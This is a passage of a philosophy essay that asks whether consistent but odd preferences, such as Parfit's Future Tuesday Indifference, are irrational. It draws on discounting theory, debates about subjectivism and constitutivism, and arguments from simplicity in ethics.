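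If his indifference lasts, the reversal disappears. He pays $20 on Monday to have the operation on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. On Tuesday he has no wish to move it back, so he doesn't pay again, and on Thursday he is still glad that it didn't happen on Wednesday.

Podgorski describes a similar character called Garfield, who strongly wants not to be in pain on Mondays, although pain feels the same to him every day. Garfield would rather have an operation without an anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with one on a Monday. He feels the same way about the past. If he learns of a childhood injury he no longer remembers, he is glad if it happened on a Tuesday and not a Monday. Podgorski invented him because Parfit's hedonist is odd in two ways, treating Tuesdays differently from other days and future Tuesdays differently from present ones. Garfield also singles out one day of the week, but what he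 thinks of a pain on a given date never depends on today's date, so nobody can charge him to change an appointment and then charge him again to change it back.

The same test sorts Parfit's other characters. The man who favours the next twelve months always counts them from the present, so his preferences shift as time passes. Two months after he chose the three weeks of pain over the two, both pains are less than a year away and count in full, so he would pay to switch to the two weeks. The Within-a-Mile Altruist keeps his preferences unless he moves house, while the Pisa man always keeps his because birthplaces don't change.

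### Discounting the future

Most people want good things soon and bad things late, and economists have a standard for how a rational person may do this. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces its history and doubts that it is a standard of rationality at all. It requires exponential discounting, which means reducing the value of a reward by the same proportion for every further month of waiting. If the discount factor is d, a reward of utility u that is n months away is now worth

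u × dⁿ.

When a month passes, every future reward is one month closer, so its present value grows by a factor of 1/d. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the person still ranks the rewards in the same order.

Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. A common formula of this type is

u / (1 + kn),

where k is a positive number. This value falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Podgorski compares five units of pleasure in one month with ten units in two months. Let the exponential discounter use d = 0.6 and the hyperbolic discounter k = 4:

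| | Five units | Ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, judged now | 3 | 3.6 |
| Exponential, judged a month later | 5 | 6 |
| Hyperbolic, judged now | 1 | 1.11 |
| Hyperbolic, judged a month later | 5 | 2 |

Both start by preferring the ten units. A month later, the exponential discounter still values them 1.2 times as much as the five, but the hyperbolic discounter now wants the five. She would pay a small fee today to swap the five units for the ten, and another fee in a month to swap them back, just as the hedonist paid twice to have his operation on the original date. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz published a theorem that others often cite as proof that only exponential discounters stick to their plans.

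Callender thinks this reading overlooks a gap. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. No exponential discounter could have both preferences. But they concern different rewards and the person holds both today, so nobody has changed their mind yet. Whether they will do so depends on what they want a year from now. Callender separates three conditions:

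- Stationarity: if we delay two rewards by the same amount, a person's present ranking of them stays the same.
- Consistency: a person's ranking of two rewards on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.
- Invariance: a person who faces the same choice later, with the same delays, makes the same choice.

Any two of these imply the third, so someone who violates stationarity can still be consistent, as long as they also violate invariance. The hyperbolic discounter could do this by becoming more patient. Today she values a reward in two months at five ninths of the same reward in one month. If she still applied that ratio a month from now, the ten units would be worth about 5.6 to her, and she would still prefer them to the five.

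Something like this may be common. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues, who offered people the same kinds of choices at two different times. They found that 43.4% of participants violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. More people violated invariance than violated either consistency or stationarity.

The man whose indifference to Tuesdays lasts is also consistent but not invariant. Asked on a Monday whether he would rather be in pain tomorrow or the day after, he chooses tomorrow. Asked on a Thursday, he doesn't mind. To use the theory of discounting to show that he is irrational, we would need to show that rationality requires invariance. The best argument Callender can find is that position in time is an arbitrary ground for a preference. He quotes Rawls, who accepted the grass counter, as denying that "the mere difference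 of location in time" is a rational ground for caring more or less. But Parfit already makes this complaint about Tuesdays, so the theory of discounting adds nothing to the case against this man.

Callender doubts that rationality requires either invariance or consistency. A hyperbolic discounter is unlikely to meet anyone able to exploit her, and her discount curve can stay so close to an exponential one that her preferences never reverse in her lifetime. Consistency also ties people to what they wanted before they learned or changed. If someone said they had bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years ago, we would find them more strange than rational.

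Callender's objection to invariance is that people age and die. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car because he didn't expect it to last that long. Now he thinks about his own age in the same way when he buys a roof or solar panels. Defenders of invariance reply that he is responding to things that come with time, such as the chance of being alive to enjoy the roof, rather than to time itself. Callender answers that we can hardly separate the two for creatures like us, and that we might not recognise the preferences of an observer outside time as our own. This may excuse someone whose patience changes with age, but it doesn't excuse the Tuesday man, since nothing else about his life changes when Tuesday comes.

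Exponential discounting also permits foolish choices. Someone with a steep enough discount rate could plan to spend a fortune in one weekend and carry out the plan without changing their mind.

### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

The man whose indifference lasts seems to be the example Parfit needs, because the man is consistent and still seems irrational. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2009 that the man stops seeming irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell sets out her view and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

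Street begins with the man whose concern for his Tuesday suffering returns at midnight, when Tuesday begins. On Monday he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. Chappell agrees that this conflict between his earlier and later selves complicates our judgement. It is almost as if a different person took over the body every Tuesday, so we may be condemning the Monday self for what he does to someone else.

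Street gives the name Indy to the man whose indifference lasts, so that he still doesn't care about the pain when Tuesday comes and the surgeon starts to cut. We have to imagine him as calm, perhaps like a Buddhist monk who has distanced himself from the pain of hot coals. Some bizarre course of evolution might have produced creatures who become indifferent to pain in this way every Tuesday. If Indy feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, it makes sense for him to have his operations then.

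Chappell objects that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he would conclude that it was Tuesday when he noticed that he no longer cared about his pain. His indifference comes from a change in how he experiences pain, not from thinking about the date. He may simply prefer to have pains when they won't make him suffer, as anyone would.

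A proper test, Chappell argues, needs someone whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If this man wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday would be as agonising for him as on any other day. Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

1. On Tuesday, the machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. It may convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
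2. On Wednesday, it gives him moderate suffering.

Someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose intense suffering on a future Tuesday over moderate suffering on another day. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and has so far been able to avoid it. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell says, he only seemed reasonable.

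This is a good reply to Street, because it shows that her defence works only if Tuesday pain is easier to bear, and so does not extend to a preference for Tuesdays as such. But it does not show that someone who chooses the intense suffering is irrational. He has always ranked suffering by its date first. His choice contradicts none of his other preferences, and he loses nothing he values by making it. Chappell concludes only that genuine indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever.

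So the argument ends with the intuition it started from, though that intuition is now harder to explain away. Apart from how much they hurt and when they happen, the two sessions don't differ in any way that could make the worse one attractive. Readers who still find the choice irrational can't be reacting to a conflict between the agent's Monday and Tuesday selves, and Street can't tell them that the pain won't really hurt.

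The deception in the example raises a difficulty. Suppose the machine doesn't hide the date. If the man knows it is Tuesday and doesn't want the pain to stop, we may doubt that he is suffering, since great pain normally includes a strong desire to be rid of it. If he does want it to stop, he cares about Tuesday's pain after all, and the reversals return. Chappell avoids both results by making the man mistaken about the day. The man then begs for the pain to end because he thinks it is Wednesday, which is consistent with not caring about Tuesdays. But it is hard to be confident about what such a person would want.

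Other examples avoid this difficulty. Garfield minds pain every day but minds it more on Mondays, so he never has to be calm in agony. The Pisa man is indifferent to other people's suffering, which they still feel in full. Anyone who finds these two irrational must be objecting to the distinctions they draw.

In the comments under *Examples of Irrational Desires*, a sceptic objected that if it is ad hoc to care about every day except Tuesday, it is also ad hoc to care about one's own happiness but not other people's, about people but not other organisms, or about happiness but not other emotions. The sceptic argued that someone who removed every such distinction would be indifferent between all outcomes. Chappell replied that preferring happiness to misery is not objectionably arbitrary, and that it all depends on which distinctions we are willing to treat as genuinely significant.

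That reply saves Parfit's verdict from absurdity, but it means nobody can call a line arbitrary without first having a view about what matters. The sceptic admitted to having no such view. Podgorski thinks readers may reasonably respond in either of two ways. They can conclude that the case against Garfield is weaker than it feels, because it relies on contested claims about reasons and desires. Or they can be so sure Garfield is irrational that they reject any theory that implies he is rational, as Parfit did.

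## Arguments that some consistent values are still irrational

Parfit thought that nobody could criticise the Tuesday man without a view about what matters. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that anyone who calls the man's preference arbitrary must accept that the date of an ordeal gives us no reason to care less about it, whereas the fact that it would hurt less does. A reason in this sense is a fact that counts in favour of wanting or doing something. Parfit believed that such reasons come from the nature of the things we want or avoid, so people have them whatever they desire.

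Subjectivists deny this, because they hold that all of a person's reasons depend on what they desire, aim at or otherwise favour, usually provided they know the facts and think clearly. Many followers of Hume accept some version of this view. If it is correct, a well-informed man who prefers the worse operation has no reason to change his mind unless the milder one would serve something he cares about.

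### Williams on reasons and motives

In *Internal and External Reasons*, an essay in his book *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits among these motives, as well as desires. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. The man believes he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't.

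Williams starts from the idea that if something is a reason for a person to act, the person could act for that reason, and to do so they would have to be motivated by it. Deliberation can give people new motives, but in his view it always builds on old ones. So if no sound deliberation could lead someone from their present motives to an action, they have no reason to do it.

On this view, people can have reasons they don't yet recognise, because deliberation includes imagination. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, credits Williams with the point that we can criticise someone who doesn't want a thing for its own sake but would want it after vividly imagining it. Suppose the Pisa man vividly imagined the death of a child born six miles from the tower and found that he wanted to prevent it. He would then have had a reason to save such children all along. But if nothing he could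 learn or imagine would move him, Williams would say he has no such reason.

Critics reply that people sometimes come to appreciate a reason through a conversion or a change of character that no deliberation could have produced. The reason might have existed before they could respond to it. Williams can rule this out only by assuming that a person's reasons must be ones they could reach by deliberating from their present motives, which his opponents deny.

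### The agony argument

Parfit thought that agony was a clear case of a reason that doesn't depend on present motives. Imagine you know that some event next year will put you in agony. You have thought about it with full information and as carefully as anyone could, but you still have no desire to avoid it, and avoiding it would serve none of your other aims. His argument then runs as follows:

1. You have a reason now to want to avoid this agony, and to try to avoid it.
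2. According to subjectivism, you have a reason to do something only if it would serve your present desires or aims, or those you would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. Avoiding the agony would serve none of these.
4. Subjectivism therefore implies that you have no reason to avoid it.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Philosophers have long objected that subjectivism gives people without moral concerns no reason to be moral. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, points out that many subjectivists can accept that result, but that it would be much harder to accept that people who don't care about their future agony have no reason to avoid it.

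One reply is that the case is impossible, because nobody is in agony without strongly wanting it to stop. Parfit agrees that you will want it to stop when it comes, but he thinks you might not care now, just as some people believe their conduct will send them to hell and still don't change it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but not fore felt". Imagining the pain vividly would make most people care about it, but perhaps not everyone.

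Sobel accepts that you have a reason to avoid the agony, but rejects the claim that subjectivists may appeal only to present desires, which he thinks Parfit stipulates without argument. Sobel instead proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Next year you will have a reason to escape the agony because you will hate it, so you have a reason today to prevent it.

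Parfit would object that this principle tells people what to care about, which subjectivists cannot do. Sobel answers that the principle applies only once a person cares about something, and that it treats a future concern for grass the same as a future concern for health. Subjectivists already accept that people have reason to take the means to their ends, whether or not they care about being efficient. The requirement that preferences be transitive also restricts where deliberation may end, yet people have always regarded it as formal. If Parfit still insisted that the principle was not subjectivist, Sobel would give up the label "subjectivist" and keep the view, since all our reasons would still come from concerns that we have no reason to have.

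Parfit's own account of pain strengthens this reply. He holds that being in pain is bad only because we dislike the sensation, and that we have no reason to like or dislike it. He denies that disliking is a kind of desire, partly because we can dislike only what we are feeling now, whereas we can want to avoid something in the future. But as Sobel says, subjectivists can still appeal to dislikes, because they believe that our reasons come from our being for or against things, and disliking a sensation is a way of being against it.

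The transfer principle gives some consistent but strange people a reason to change. If the Tuesday man starts to care about his pain again at midnight, he will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the operation, so he also has one on Monday. But in the version that Street defends, which *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* disputes, he stays calm throughout Tuesday and so has no later reason to transfer. The agony argument does not apply to him either, because by Parfit's account a sensation that he never minds is not agony.

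Garfield, who strongly wants his pains not to fall on Mondays, is harder to classify. He would dislike the pain of an operation equally on a Monday or any other day, so his dislike gives him equal reason to avoid both. But a subjectivist will usually say that his lasting desire about Mondays gives him a reason too. To call Garfield irrational, Parfit must also claim that this desire gives him no reason at all. The agony argument does not establish this, because even if some reasons do not depend on desires, others might.

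### Caring about one's future reasons

Other subjectivists think Sobel conceded too much. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) describes a young hiker who leaps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. If he falls and is disabled, he will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. When told this, he says he doesn't care at all. According to the transfer principle, he still has a reason to be careful.

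Shemmer doubts that a subjectivist can justify this principle. Sobel says people serve their own concerns by following it, but this assumes that future concerns already count among the concerns a person should serve now. Sobel also points out that a person remains the same person over time. Shemmer replies that someone's birthday in ten years is still their birthday, but they have no reason to celebrate it today. And if someone knows that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, it isn't obvious that he must start helping that future self make money.

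The principle also leaves open how much future reasons should weigh. People differ widely in how they treat pain a year from now and pain in sixty years. Some of the difference comes from uncertainty about whether the pain will happen, and some from how much they care. Shemmer thinks that calling all of this irrational would mean calling nearly everyone irrational.

He proposes instead that all reasons come from present desires, but that many people's present desires give them good grounds to treat their future reasons as having authority now. Someone who wants her life to go well might adopt a policy of stopping after two glasses of wine. An ordinary policy protects her only while she doesn't reconsider it. If the conversation turns to drinking policies and she thinks hers through, she could want a third glass strongly enough to abandon the policy.

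Shemmer compares some policies to a constitution, which ordinary laws cannot override and a simple majority cannot amend. Certain desires do not count against such a policy even when the person reconsiders it. He argues that people can be justified in protecting policies this way because they often misjudge what they really care about, so a desire that seems important at the time may be a poor guide.

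This explains why future health can properly outweigh a strong temptation, and why it may do so more for one person than for another. It doesn't guarantee that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and Shemmer denies that everyone does. The hiker has a reason to be careful if he is wrong about what he cares about, but he may have none if he is right.

Sobel and Shemmer reject different premises of Parfit's argument. Sobel denies that only present desires count, while Shemmer denies that future agony always gives us a reason now. Shemmer's evidence is that people treat their futures in many different ways without seeming irrational. This evidence is better for pensions and diets than for agony, since most people would find complete indifference to it very strange. But a subjectivist can explain that reaction, because nearly everyone cares about avoiding agony and may wrongly assume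 that everyone must.

### What valuing anything commits us to

Some philosophers try to avoid this conflict of intuitions by starting from what it is to be an agent. *The Magic of Constitutivism* defines constitutivism as the view that we can derive a substantive account of reasons for action from abstract premises about action and agency. If the derivation worked, the Pisa man could not dismiss the result as somebody else's values, because he acts and deliberates like everyone else.

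Christine Korsgaard gave an influential argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Its main steps are roughly these:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in the ways they think of themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a friend.
3. A person can give up any one of these identities but must have some, because without any they would have no reason to do anything.
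4. This need comes from being human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective creature that needs reasons. So anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private, so anyone who values their own humanity must also value the humanity of others.

To support the last step, Korsgaard imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. She argues that you can't hear these words as mere noise, and that once you understand them, you have acknowledged the stranger as a person whose reasons are reasons for you too. If she is right, the Pisa man is inconsistent after all, since he values some people's lives but gives no weight to the lives of others who are just as human.

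Gibbard (1999) imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula in *Morality as consistency in living*, a reply to Korsgaard. This man, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Like the Pisa man, he could satisfy all four axioms.

Caligula can agree that he needs reasons, and that he could not have any if he were not a reflective creature, without agreeing that he must therefore value being one. A person who loves paintings couldn't enjoy them without eyesight, but this doesn't commit her to valuing eyesight for its own sake. Even if Caligula did value his own humanity, he could still deny that he must value other people's. When his victim cries out, he understands that she has a reason to want him to stop, but this need not give him a reason to stop. A chess player likewise understands why her opponent wants to protect his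 king, and uses that knowledge to attack it.

Korsgaard could say that Caligula has misunderstood what a reason is. But that reply relies on her claim that reasons are shared, which is the part of her argument that he most clearly has grounds to reject. Julia Markovits has since argued in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily incoherent. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) praises her for showing openly which steps an opponent would have to resist, and then tries to resist them.

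Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised an objection that applies even if Korsgaard's derivation succeeds. If something must value humanity to count as an agent, Caligula could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", something very much like an agent but without that commitment. He would go on making and carrying out plans as before. Similarly, a chess player must try to checkmate her opponent to count as playing chess, but this gives her no reason to play chess instead of a slightly different game.

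Defenders of constitutivism often reply that people can't stop being agents the way they can quit a game of chess, since even someone who asks whether to be an agent is deliberating, which is something agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers another answer, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons with real authority even if they had no further reason to be agents.

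Both replies may be right about the kind of agency that nobody can avoid. But Caligula already has that kind, since he deliberates, forms intentions and acts on them. He therefore meets the standard for agency unless it also requires valuing humanity, in which case we need to know why he can't do without valuing it. The replies help Korsgaard only if she can show that ordinary deliberation already includes valuing humanity.

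### Smith's ideal agents

Michael Smith has tried to derive moral reasons from a thinner idea of agency. He once argued that people are more rational when their desires are more unified, but he now accepts that a unified and coherent set of desires can still be idiosyncratic. His later argument starts from kinds of things that have their own standard of excellence, based on what they do. A better parasite, for example, is one that is better at living off its host. Similarly, a better agent is one that is better at learning about the world and satisfying its desires in it.

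Smith thinks that an ideal agent's success must be robust, meaning that it cannot depend on luck. But an agent's desires may change, and its earlier self could then obstruct its later self. Other agents could obstruct it too. A Humean can suppose that an ideal agent's desires happen to fit with everyone else's, or that it is powerful enough to dominate others, but the agent's success would then be fragile.

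Smith therefore argues that every ideal agent has two strong desires. One is for all agents to be able to learn about the world and get what they want. The other is not to interfere with their use of that ability, unless they are using it to interfere with others. He also holds that each person's reasons for action depend on what an ideal version of that person would want them to do. So on his view everyone, including Caligula, has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them.

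Michael Bukoski objected in 2016 that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses, to mean either an excellent example of its kind or a fully rational person whose desires determine what we have reason to do. Knowing what makes an excellent parasite gives nobody a reason to become one, so Smith must show that excellence as an agent is different. Bukoski also questioned the assumption that an ideal agent must be able to stay ideal, since a good missile destroys itself. He also asked why an agent should treat other people like its own future self.

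Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, answers these objections, though she is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds. Against the charge of ambiguity, she argues that an agent without the desires that protect its own abilities might damage its capacity to form true beliefs. It would then have the right beliefs about what is desirable only by luck, and a fully rational agent cannot depend on that kind of luck.

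The missile finishes its task when it hits the target, but agents never finish theirs. Spending time with friends is never complete in the way that telling a joke is complete at the punch line. Lindeman thinks pursuing what we value for its own sake is like spending time with friends, so an agent always needs to preserve its abilities.

Lindeman then argues that an agent should care about other people's abilities because we rely on other people, as well as on our own past selves, for knowledge, resources and freedom from interference. If Caligula blinds a surgeon, he may later need an operation that only she could have performed. He will almost certainly never need most of his victims, but Lindeman replies that an ideal agent must have everything within its control that it might need, however unlikely.

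This standard is very demanding, and Caligula can ask Enoch's question about it. He may want to be good at getting what he wants, and so take care of his surgeons, without wanting protection against every conceivable misfortune. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch allowed that Smith's theory, if Smith is right, is better placed than earlier versions to meet the objections. But the theory still needs an argument that failing to meet the standard of robustness is failing to respond to reasons.

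Even if the theory succeeds, it permits many strange values. Smith now says he was wrong to worry about arbitrary desires outside morality, because people may live however they like as long as they help others and don't interfere. The man who counts blades of grass could therefore be ideal, while the Pisa man could not, since he has no desire to help people born elsewhere. But Smith is vague about how strong that desire must be, so someone who cared a little about everyone and enormously about people born near the tower might pass.

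### The burden of proof

These arguments share a difficulty. The eccentric can deny any premise that says something in particular matters, such as agony or humanity, so an argument that relies on one assumes what he disputes. If a premise requires only that his attitudes fit together, he can accept it and keep his values. The transfer principle is a partial exception. It applies to the man whose concern returns on Tuesday, but only because he himself will care about the pain.

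Smith met a version of this problem in his earlier work, where he hoped to show that all ideal reasoners would want the same things. He now uses two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, to illustrate what went wrong. Each considers the other's arguments carefully and makes his own beliefs and desires as coherent as he can. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, while Shcanlon comes to believe in principles that people could justify to one another. To say that one of them began from bad premises, we would need to know what is desirable, which is what the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to tell us. Smith (2025) adds in *The Ethics of Agency* that someone could begin with moral convictions that most people find abhorrent and still hold them after making all of his beliefs coherent.

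But Parfit could be right about the Tuesday man even if he can't persuade him. Some people might refuse to accept that past experience is evidence about the future, and we could not argue them out of it without relying on past experience. Most of us would still think they were mistaken. Parfit can likewise say that he knows agony gives us reasons, and use this as a premise even if the Tuesday man rejects it.

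The Humean also relies on a claim that the eccentric's desires do not support. Subjectivists say that desires provide reasons, and Sobel points out that they must say this even about a person who doesn't care whether it is true. They also can't let each person's desires determine what counts as good deliberation. So it is unfair to demand that Parfit use only premises the eccentric accepts while treating subjectivism as needing no defence. But subjectivists need only assume that what people care about matters to what they should do, which many of their opponents partly accept, whereas Parfit has to defend particular claims about what is worth caring about.

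### Irrational, mistaken or dangerous

Philosophers disagree partly because they use "irrational" for different faults. Some use it only for structural faults. T. M. Scanlon, for example, reserves it for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgement about what they have reason to do. A smoker who believes she has decisive reason to quit but does not intend to try is irrational in this sense, although her belief may be true.

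Being mistaken about reasons is different from being inconsistent. If the Tuesday man sincerely believes that pain matters less on Tuesdays and plans accordingly, his attitudes are consistent, but if Parfit is right, his belief is false. The Pisa man might not have a false belief. He could admit that birthplace doesn't make a life more important and say that he just happens to care about it. We would then have to say that he fails to respond to reasons, not that he is mistaken about them. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly enough to cover this fault too, so a Humean cannot refute him just by showing that such people's preferences are consistent.

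People can also be bad or dangerous whatever we say about their reasons. Williams described a man who treats his wife badly and, when told he has a reason to be nicer to her, says he doesn't care. Williams thought we could call this man ungrateful, selfish and brutal, but that it might be false to say he had a reason to change. Likewise, we can refuse to employ the Pisa man as a lifeguard without settling the dispute about subjectivism. Other eccentrics, such as the man who counts grass, are harmless, and the Tuesday man is mainly a danger to himself.

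The history of twentieth-century ethics helps explain why many philosophers want to say more than this. According to Smith, the emotivists, who thought that moral judgements express feelings or desires instead of beliefs, agreed with Hume that what people want for its own sake is neither rational nor irrational. This seemed to imply that the deepest disagreement between the Allies and the Nazis was a difference in desires, which no rational argument could settle. After the Second World War, many philosophers could not believe this. But someone who accepts it can still believe that the Nazis were evil and that it was right to fight them.

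Treating these charges as the same can also lead to bad predictions. Thinking more clearly might make Caligula kinder if he were cruel only because his desires conflicted, but if he is already coherent, it will only help him find better ways to hurt people. An incoherent Caligula would be less dangerous, since he might lose his money to a money pump.

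## Whether a simpler set of values is a more rational one

To persuade the Tuesday man to avoid all future pain, we would have to claim that pain matters on every day of the week, and he can deny that. Simplicity might offer a criticism that does not depend on what matters. Other things being equal, scientists prefer simpler theories. They would reject a law of gravity that made an exception within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, even if nobody had tested the law there. Perhaps a similar exception counts against a set of final values, such as those of the man who cares only about people born near the tower. The Tuesday man's rule, "avoid pain except on Tuesdays", is longer in English than "avoid pain" and uses more concepts.

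In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky defends transhumanism by appealing to its simplicity. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend people's lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to rescue a six-year-old girl from a railway track and cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. Yudkowsky thinks that by the same rule, that life and health are good, we should restore a sickly 120-year-old to full vigour if we ever can. Someone who accepts the rule for the girl but thinks it bad to extend a healthy life at 150 must choose an age at which life stops being good, and justify it. Without an age limit, the rule has no special cases, so it takes "fewer bits to specify".

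An age limit looks arbitrary if age itself is what matters. But opponents of life extension may care about whether someone has had a fair share of life, or still has things they want to do, and treat age only as a rough sign of this. Yudkowsky also argues that any upper bound on the value of a longer life would be an inelegant special case, but not every bound is. If t years of life have a value of t/(t + 1), one formula covers every length of life and the value never reaches 1.

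Yudkowsky thinks people value many things. The essay lists life, health, beauty, happiness, fun, laughter, challenge and learning, and he has argued elsewhere that human values are too complex for any short rule to capture. This is compatible with his argument for simplicity if he wants to remove exceptions from each good without reducing the number of goods. But dropping beauty from the list would also make it simpler. If that would be a loss and dropping the age limit is an improvement, something besides simplicity must explain the difference.

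### Simplicity as evidence of truth

In science, simplicity can be evidence that a theory is true. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If two students hand in identical essays, their teacher should conclude that they wrote them together, unless she was nearly certain beforehand that they hadn't. Identical essays are quite likely if the students collaborated, and almost impossible if they worked separately. Her explanation is simpler because it has one cause instead of two, but she should accept it because it makes the evidence more likely.

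Zhao applies the same reasoning to ethics. Most people think it is wrong to injure others, to break promises and to fail to return a kindness. These might be separate duties, or the acts might all be wrong because of one feature they share, such as causing suffering. If the duties are separate, each of n kinds of act could have turned out to be wrong or permissible whatever was true of the others, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns. If a single feature explains which acts are wrong, the pattern depends only on which feature it is, so m candidate features give only m patterns. For ten kinds of act and twelve candidate features, there are 1,024 patterns in the first case and 12 in the second, so the actual pattern was much more likely in advance if a single feature explains it.

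Single principles rarely fit all our judgements, so Zhao treats the judgements as evidence that may be mistaken. Suppose we start with equal confidence in the two views, and each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong. There are twelve equally likely candidate features, and the best of them conflicts with exactly one of our judgements. If we ignore the other eleven features, the probability of our judgements is

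(1/12) × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ if there is a single principle, and

1/2ⁿ if the duties are separate.

The error rate does not affect the second figure, because every pattern was equally likely to begin with.

| Kinds of act | Single principle | Separate duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.49% | 1.56% | Separate duties ahead by 3.2 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.40% | 0.39% | About even |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.10% | Single principle ahead by 3.3 to 1 |

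Each further judgement that the principle matches multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each one it conflicts with divides them by five, so it needs about three matches to make up for one conflict. If the principle conflicted with two of the ten judgements instead of one, the odds would favour separate duties by 2.7 to 1.

We can apply this reasoning to the Tuesday man, supposing he sincerely judges that pain matters on six days of the week and not on Tuesdays. Suppose we give half our initial confidence to the rule that pain matters every day, and divide the other half equally among the seven rules that each leave out one day. If each of his judgements has a 10% chance of being wrong, the odds after hearing them are about 1.4 to 1 that there is an exception, since the Tuesday rule fits all seven judgements and the simpler rule fits six. If we add the judgements of an ordinary person who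 thinks pain matters every day, and whose errors are independent of his, the odds become about 6.5 to 1 that there is no exception. The two people's judgements together support the simpler rule and the Tuesday rule equally, so the simpler rule comes out ahead of the Tuesday rule because we gave it seven times as much initial confidence, and the man could ask us to justify that.

### Fit with our judgements

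W. D. Ross thought that our moral convictions should usually win when they conflict with a simple theory. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that there are several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people. Each counts for or against an act, but other duties can outweigh it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), he believed nothing more basic unites these duties. He valued "loyalty to the facts" above "a hastily reached simplicity". He also thought a mature person can see that such a duty is real by considering it, much as they can see that a mathematical axiom is true.

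If Ross is right, our judgements about these duties are much more reliable than the 10% error rate assumed above. With an error rate of 1%, separate duties would be slightly ahead even with ten kinds of act, by about 1.3 to 1. Ross could also object to treating each duty like a coin toss. If it is self-evident that breaking a promise counts against an act, there was never an even chance that it would not, so a theory deserves less credit for predicting it.

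Michael Huemer also believes in moral truths and relies on intuitions, but he thinks that many intuitions come from local prejudice or the wording of a question. Zhao points out that it therefore makes sense for him to favour a theory that overturns more of them. How simple someone expects the moral truth to be also matters. Philosophers who think that moral facts are part of the natural world often expect them to have simple explanations, as other natural facts do. Those who think that moral facts lie outside nature have less reason to expect this. Someone who began with odds of four to one in favour of separate duties would still favour them after the ten judgements.

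Pluralists, who think there are several basic values, also appeal to regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can reasonably regret an option they were right to reject. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to look after a sick child may have chosen correctly and still have lost something. This would be strange if one option simply offered more of the same value than the other. A monist, who believes in a single basic value, could reply that we can miss a particular friend's company even if friendship and health are good for the same reason. But Ruth Chang warns that the simpler a monist's account of value, the less likely it is to explain such complexities. If the monist makes it more complicated, it comes to resemble pluralism.

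### If there are no moral truths

Zhao's argument shows only that a simpler theory may be more likely to be true, so it works only if there are moral truths. He uses "moral realism" for the view that moral truths exist in a demanding sense of "truth", whether or not they depend on minds. Moral anti-realists deny this. Some think all moral claims rest on a false assumption. Others, called non-cognitivists, think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval instead of describing facts. If there are no moral facts, a theory that conflicts with our judgements can't make up for that conflict by being closer to the facts.

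Quasi-realists are non-cognitivists who want to keep talking about moral truth. They think that saying it is true that theft is wrong is just another way of saying that theft is wrong. They could try to restate the argument in terms of how confident we are in moral claims. But Michael Smith points out that disapproval varies only in strength, which seems to show how wrong we think an act is, not how sure we are. Nicholas Makins suggests that someone's confidence depends on how unmixed their attitudes are. Zhao replies that the argument also needs degrees of confidence in one moral claim given another, and that nobody has shown why confidence understood this way should follow the laws of probability. He doubts that quasi-realists can overcome these difficulties but does not rule it out.

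Anti-realists might instead value simple moral theories because such theories are easier to use. Ordinary moral views are untidy and sometimes conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt equally bound to join the resistance and to stay at home with his mother. People may also call the same policy safe when they hear that it has a 90% chance of success and risky when they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure.

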